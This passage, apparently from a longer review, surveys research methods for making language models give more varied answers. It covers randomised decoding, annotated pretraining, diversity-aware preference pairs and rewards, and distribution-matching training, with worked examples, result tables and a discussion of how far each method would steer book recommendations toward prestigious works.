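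A more drastic version comes from Luo, King and colleagues, in *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*. Their method, Recoding-Decoding, is for people on a long search, such as a student looking for a research topic, who need to see far more than the first few suggestions. It works as follows:

1. A program picks a random word from a list of 2,000 common English nouns and puts it before the request, as in "Related to FOOD".
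2. It picks the first three letters of a random common word and places them where the model's next sentence will begin.
3. The model completes the sentence in its usual way.
4. The program adds the sentence to the answer and repeats the process with a new noun and new letters.

A final pass corrects the grammar. If the request is for a world history book topic, "FOOD" and "Pas" might lead to pasta and the Silk Road, while "SKY" and "Tib" might lead to Tibetan sky burials. The model doesn't have to choose at random, because the program has already moved it away from its usual opening.

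The researchers asked GPT-5.1 1,000 times for five interesting battlefields. Ordinary requests produced only 19 different battlefields, all in Europe and America, including Gettysburg and Waterloo. Recoding-Decoding produced 1,307, spread across much of the world. Across 50 brainstorming topics, it produced nearly all the ideas that ordinary requests did, while ordinary requests produced only 30% to 40% of its ideas.

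It also did well on small sets of answers. Luo and colleagues ran 100 open-ended prompts five times each and counted how often all five answers were different:

| Source of answers | Prompts with five different answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 15% |
| People | 82% |
| Verbalized sampling | 85% |
| Recoding-Decoding | 95% |

A higher figure isn't necessarily better. If people agree on some answers because those answers are good, a method that almost never repeats itself may be too varied.

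Relevance scores were high, at 0.98 for the battlefields, but they don't measure accuracy. Making a model complete "Pas" or "Tib" could lead it to invent something that fits. Luo and colleagues left fact-checking out of the final pass because it tended to turn unusual answers back into conventional ones, so someone using the method for research would have to check the results separately.

For recommendations, the random noun also changes the request. A person who asks for a great film and gets one "related to food" gets variety unrelated to their taste. The model may also name the most famous film about food, because it still completes each sentence in its usual way. The method should reduce exposure bias across subjects, but probably not within each one.

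### When asking for something else stops working

All these methods assume that the model can still produce the alternatives. The simplest method, asking for a different kind of answer, relies on this most directly. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training a model towards one default makes it less able to depart from that default.

They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. There were six such pairs of values, and the researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each side. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 with SFT, and repeated the experiment with DPO on the first and RLHF on the second. At points throughout training, they measured three things on new questions:

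- which action the model chose when the prompt didn't mention values
- whether it followed an instruction to answer according to each side
- whether it could identify which action expressed each side

With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every question, as intended. But they also became steadily worse at following instructions to take the other side, which they had done well before training. When a model failed to follow an instruction, it chose the trained side whatever the prompt had asked for. The decline extended to topics left out of the training, such as work and family, and was greater when the KL penalty was weaker.

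A model might fail to follow an instruction because it refuses, or because it can no longer identify the answer the instruction calls for. The results mostly fit the second explanation, since models became worse at identifying the requested answer at about the same rate as they became worse at giving it, and they usually failed at both on the same questions. When answering in their own words, some models could still argue for the other side after they had stopped choosing it from two options, though this ability also declined with more training.

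The researchers then took the final versions of Llama 3.1, which scored near zero on both tests, and trained them briefly to recognise each side. Recognition and instruction-following both rose above 90%, while the default stayed largely the same. The two tests use similar wording, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with that kind of prompt. Still, the result suggests that a developer can keep a narrow default without giving up the alternatives. Users can't apply this remedy or the researchers' other proposal, stance-distribution matching, which changes the training objective.

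The experiment is about values, and nobody has repeated it with books, films or styles. Each copy also learned to favour only one side of one question, whereas developers train commercial assistants on many kinds of request, including requests for particular styles. That mixture probably protects some of their flexibility. Matters of taste also rarely have just two opposing options, so a model that has lost one alternative to a famous novel may still have thousands of others.

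Some of the earlier cases look similar, but none of those studies measured how well the model followed the same request before post-training. The models Heuser tested rhymed about half the time when asked for unrhymed verse, and the book lists hardly changed when Toro Isaza and Kopp asked for a global canon. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that stories stayed alike even when the prompt told the model to avoid its earlier ones. A model may fail at these requests because it never learned enough about the alternative, or because the instruction was vague.

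Poetry would be a good way to test this, because a poem either rhymes or doesn't. Researchers could ask a base model and its post-trained versions to pick out the unrhymed poem from a pair, then to write an unrhymed poem themselves. If a post-trained model could still recognize unrhymed poems but kept writing rhymed ones, its problem would be different from the one Dierking and colleagues found.

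## Widening the range by changing the training

To make a model give varied answers without a special prompt, developers have to change what it learns. They can alter the training examples, the pairs of answers that preference tuning compares, the reward, or the distribution of answers that training aims for.

### Broader and annotated examples

The most direct change is to train on more varied text. The method in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) continues a base model's pretraining on a wide range of creative writing before any reinforcement learning. The resulting model doesn't follow instructions well, so the developers take the difference between an existing assistant's parameters and those of its base model, scale it by a factor between 0 and 1, and add it to the new model's parameters.

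If the SFT examples are narrow, however, they can undo the benefit of broad pretraining. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, try to stop the model from learning the narrow part. Their method separates what an answer is about from how well it is written:

1. Before pretraining, another model writes short tags for each passage, such as its topic, setting and characters. The tags go in front of the passage, so the new model learns to predict tags from the preceding text and then the passage from its tags.
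2. For SFT, each example answer also gets tags, placed between the prompt and the answer. Training penalises errors in the answer but ignores errors in the tags. The model learns to write a good answer to fit the tags, without learning which tags are common in the SFT data.
3. When a user makes a request, the model generates tags first and then an answer that fits them.

If z stands for the tags, the aim is

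π(y | x) = Σ_z R(z | x) Q(y | x, z),

where R comes from pretraining and Q from SFT. Suppose the pretraining text sets stories in fifty places, but 90% of the SFT stories take place in a village. Ordinary SFT teaches the model to choose a village 90% of the time. Under the new method, it should keep using all fifty places.

Springer and colleagues trained models of three sizes and asked for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled eight features of each story, such as its genre, location and main character's name. The table gives the average entropy of the labels, which is higher when the stories vary more.

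| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Annotated training | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper's headline figure of 85% is the best of its three results. Average scores on nine reasoning and knowledge benchmarks stayed within 1.4 points of those after ordinary SFT. The stories were also more varied for the same judged quality. Models this small don't write well, though, and one of the paper's examples follows a soaring crime rate with "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field".

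The method's main drawback is that it has to start at pretraining, so a developer can't apply it to a finished model. When the researchers added tags only at the SFT stage, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, much closer to the score from ordinary SFT. The largest model in the study learned from 50 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of Olmo 3's total, so nobody knows how well the method works at commercial scale.

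Developers can also make the fine-tuning examples as varied as the people they want the model to represent. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned their four small models on real answers to three social surveys. With more than about 3,000 examples, the typical chance that two answers matched was within 10% of the human figure for every model and survey. Fine-tuning on human-written programs also moved all four models towards the human level of variety, including the two that had started too varied.

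Small datasets could make repetition worse. Qwen3.5-2B, which started closest to the human level, became more than twice as likely as people to repeat an answer on one survey before more data corrected it. Springer and colleagues, by contrast, found that more SFT examples made stories less varied. The two results are compatible because in each case the model moved towards its examples, and the survey answers had the variety of a human population, unlike the general instruction data.

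Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the chance of two model answers matching can't differ from the chance of two human answers matching by more than the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions. With a divergence of 0.01, the difference is at most 0.1. That limit is useful for a survey question on which people agree 58% of the time, but weak for book recommendations. If two people would name the same book 2% of the time, the model could still repeat itself 12% of the time, six times as often.

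### Preference pairs that favour rare answers

When a reward model scores a batch of answers for preference tuning, developers commonly pair the best answer with the worst. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO objective but choose the pairs differently. Their method, DivPO, puts answers near the top of the score range in one pool and those near the bottom in another. It then picks the rarest answer in the top pool as the winner and the most common answer in the bottom pool as the loser.

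Suppose a model gives six answers to a request for a good novel, with scores from 2 to 8. Each pool covers 30% of that range, so the top pool starts at 6.2 and the bottom pool ends at 3.8.

| Answer | Score | Model's probability | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous novel, clear summary | 8.0 | 30% | Top |
| Another famous novel, clear summary | 7.4 | 12% | Top |
| Little-known novel, clear summary | 6.5 | 1% | Top |
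| Famous novel, vague summary | 5.0 | 15% | Neither |
| Famous novel, wrong plot | 3.5 | 8% | Bottom |
| Little-known novel, wrong plot | 2.0 | 0.5% | Bottom |

The usual rule pairs the first answer with the last, which could teach the model to prefer famous novels as well as accurate summaries. DivPO instead pairs the clear summary of the little-known novel, as the preferred answer, with the summary that gets the famous novel's plot wrong. The model still learns to be accurate, but from a pair in which the accurate answer is also the unusual one.

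Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on Llama 3.1 8B. When asked 10,000 times to invent a person, the original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The share of valid answers that were distinct, averaged across names, birthplaces and occupations, was 24% for the original model, 20% after standard DPO and about 45% after DivPO. When training used fresh answers from the model at every step, the share was 8.5% for DPO and 54% for the best version of DivPO. The quality score hardly changed in any run. Invented names counted the same as real ones, which matters because banning a model's favourite names led to names like Zorvath.

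DivPO increased the diversity of stories less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity over DPO, but this figure is for lists of five keywords, and the quality score fell by 6.4%. When the original Llama model turned the keywords into one-paragraph stories, those from the same version of DivPO had only 15% more distinct words than those from DPO, and their quality score was 2% lower. With the most permissive setting, the stories had 30% more distinct words and a 7% lower quality score.

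In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) keep all the pairs but give more weight to some. They multiply each pair's penalty by the winner's average distance from the other answers to the same prompt, so a winner with an average distance of 0.6 counts three times as much as one with 0.2. They trained on stories from r/WritingPrompts and used readers' votes to measure quality.

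Their best model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, matched the diversity of a human-written dataset, with quality similar to GPT-4o's. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports a 23% gain in diversity and a loss in quality of about 5%. In one test, the prompt was a line spoken to a trembling new king. GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous rulers, while the retrained model's stories included one about bear princes and another set underwater. Some of the difference may come from training on human stories rather than from the weighting. The method also needs several stories per prompt. With too few, quality dropped until the researchers adjusted the objective or used only high-quality examples.

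Length can complicate these comparisons. The method in *Diverse, not Short* therefore selects pairs of similar length, and training on 3,000 of these pairs was enough to increase diversity in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 models.

A set of stories can score higher on diversity and still repeat the same plot. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examines how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall. Both still varied little, even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. Most of the gains above were measured by counting words or calculating distances between embeddings, so they may overstate how different the stories would seem to a reader.

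### Raising the reward for unlikely answers

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, also describes CRPO, a method that explicitly rewards novelty and surprise. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a more specific correction, MARA, which gives a good but unlikely answer just enough extra reward to make it as likely as a common one.

Since the usual objective multiplies the starting odds by e^(reward gap/β), the two answers end up equally likely when

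R(rare) − R(common) = β log[π_ref(common) / π_ref(rare)].

Suppose two equally good answers start at 90% and 10%, both have a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. The required gap is 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22.

| | Common answer | Rare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 90% | 10% |
| Original reward | 1 | 1 |
| Best distribution with the original reward | 90% | 10% |
| Corrected reward | 1 | 1.22 |
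| Best distribution with the corrected reward | 50% | 50% |

The extra 0.22 multiplies the rare answer's odds by e^(0.22/0.1), or about 9, which cancels its disadvantage. With a smaller β, a smaller bonus has the same effect. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity without lowering quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

For book recommendations, it matters whether each reply or each book counts as one answer. If 900 acceptable replies recommend one novel and 100 recommend another, making every reply equally likely still gives the first novel 90% of the recommendations. Famous books may well have more acceptable replies, because there is more to say about them.

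Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which works on outcomes instead, so a developer could count all replies that name the same book as one outcome. The method divides each answer's reward by the share of the current batch that has the same outcome. If nine of ten answers name one book and the tenth names another, all with a reward of 1, each of the nine receives 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and the tenth receives 1/0.1, or 10. Training then shifts probability to the rarer book until both are equally frequent. When rewards differ and there is no KL penalty, each outcome's final share is proportional to its reward, so books scoring 7.1 and 7.0 would get 50.4% and 49.6%.

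Proportional shares are a problem if poor answers receive some reward. With two good books scoring 7 and fifty poor ones scoring 1, the poor books would together make up 78% of the recommendations. MARA avoids this by raising the reward only for answers that are good enough.

Sinha and colleagues tested their method on reasoning problems with many valid solutions. They added it to GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows the share of valid solutions that the trained models found.

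| Problem | GRPO | With inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Working out causes from experiments | 16% | 44% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes from a top view | 32% | 90% |
| Explaining genetic interactions | 10% | 61% |

In a drug-design test, the number of different molecules above a strict quality threshold rose from 418 to 1,580, so the extra variety didn't come from poor candidates. But results depended on how many answers the model generated at a time. On the first problem, the best setting with groups of four found only 18% of the solutions. An outcome also has to appear before it can receive a bonus, and a book that the model names once in 1,000 replies would appear in fewer than 2% of groups of 16.

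Counting outcomes is harder for stories, because few are identical and it isn't obvious which ones count as the same. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues instead reward a group of answers for both quality and differences in meaning (*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, 2026).

### Training towards a chosen distribution

Giving every perspective an equal share is not always the right goal, so Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify how often each one should appear. Their method, stance-distribution matching, uses one model to identify the prompts to which the target applies and another to place each answer on a scale between two opposing views. Training then penalizes a mix of views that differs from the target.

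In theory, the final share of each view is proportional to

(its share without the penalty)^(1−α) × (its target share)^α,

where α runs from 0 with no penalty to 1 for an exact match. Suppose ordinary RLHF would produce a 98% to 2% split and the target is 50% each. With α at 0.5, the two views get weights of √(0.98 × 0.5) = 0.7 and √(0.02 × 0.5) = 0.1, which gives a split of 87.5% to 12.5%.

The researchers tried this in two settings with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, rewarding one side of one cultural value and setting a target mix for another. The model learned to favour the rewarded side, and its answers on the second value moved closer to the target. The test is preliminary, and the method pools answers across prompts, so a model could meet the target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues consider that acceptable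 for values, but it would not help someone who keeps asking for a good book and getting the same title.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, train a model to follow a distribution given in the prompt. Scoring a whole group of answers on how well it matches the target doesn't work with GRPO, because every answer gets the same score and none is above average. They therefore give each answer its own reward:

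2 × (target share of this outcome − its share among the other answers in the group).

In a group of nine common answers and one rare answer, with a target of 50% for each kind, each common answer matches eight of the other nine. Its reward is 2 × (0.5 − 8/9), or about −0.78. The rare answer matches none of the others, so its reward is 2 × 0.5, or 1.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on simple probability distributions and tested it on types of distribution it hadn't seen in training. They measured total variation distance from the target and subtracted the error expected from a perfect sampler. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests instruction-following.

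| Method | Remaining error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| The new reward | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Supervised training reduced the error almost as much as the new reward did, but it did far more damage to the model's other abilities. The new reward removed only about a third of the error on unfamiliar distributions, compared with 79% on most of the distributions used in training.

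A second experiment used more realistic distributions. After training on coloured balls drawn from an urn and on opinion polls, the model also sampled more accurately from the book preferences of different demographic groups. Its error on the book task fell by 61% to 72%, though training lowered its MMLU score by 2.1 points. The prompt stated each group's preferences, so the model only had to reproduce them. Someone who asks for a good book doesn't provide these figures, so a developer would have to decide whose preferences to use.

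### What would happen to prestige

The book experiment comes closest to a test of taste, but it doesn't measure how famous or acclaimed the books are. The other experiments measure the variety of invented people, stories, opinions, programs and molecules. A more varied model could still recommend nothing but classics, as three imaginary models show:

| Recommendations | Acclaimed books | Chance two answers match |
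|---|---|---|
| One classic every time | 100% | 100% |
| Ten classics equally often | 100% | 10% |
| One classic half the time, fifty unacclaimed novels at 1% each | 50% | 25.5% |

The second model's recommendations are the most varied of the three, but they are all acclaimed books. A study would need to measure both variety and the share of acclaimed books to tell whether training had led a model to recommend other kinds of books or only to alternate among classics.

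These methods would probably differ in how much they lead a model to favor prestigious works. Annotated training preserves the mix learned in pretraining, including any advantage classics have there. Fine-tuning on human recommendations would copy the preferences of whoever supplied them, so a model trained on critics' lists would have different defaults from one trained on library loans.

DivPO and MARA favour good answers that the model rarely gives, whatever their reputation. An acclaimed but rarely mentioned film such as *Pather Panchali* could gain as much as an obscure thriller. Both methods rely on a reward to decide which answers are good. If the reward model scored answers higher for prizes or serious themes, the rare answers that counted as good could all be prestigious.

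One small result suggests that training for variety can move a model's recommendations away from the canon. Before its retraining in *Forty Shades of Blue*, Qwen3-8B recommended *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. Afterward, at least four of its six new titles were recent popular novels. Six answers are too few to show whether this would happen reliably.

Stance-distribution matching could address prestige directly if a developer replaced the opposing views with acclaimed and unacclaimed books. Someone would then have to choose what share each group should get and decide whose acclaim counts, much as Krea chose an artistic direction for its image model. The method would change how often each group appears, but not the proportions within it. If *To Kill a Mockingbird* made up 95% of the acclaimed recommendations, a target of half acclaimed and half unacclaimed would still leave it with 47.5%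 of all recommendations.
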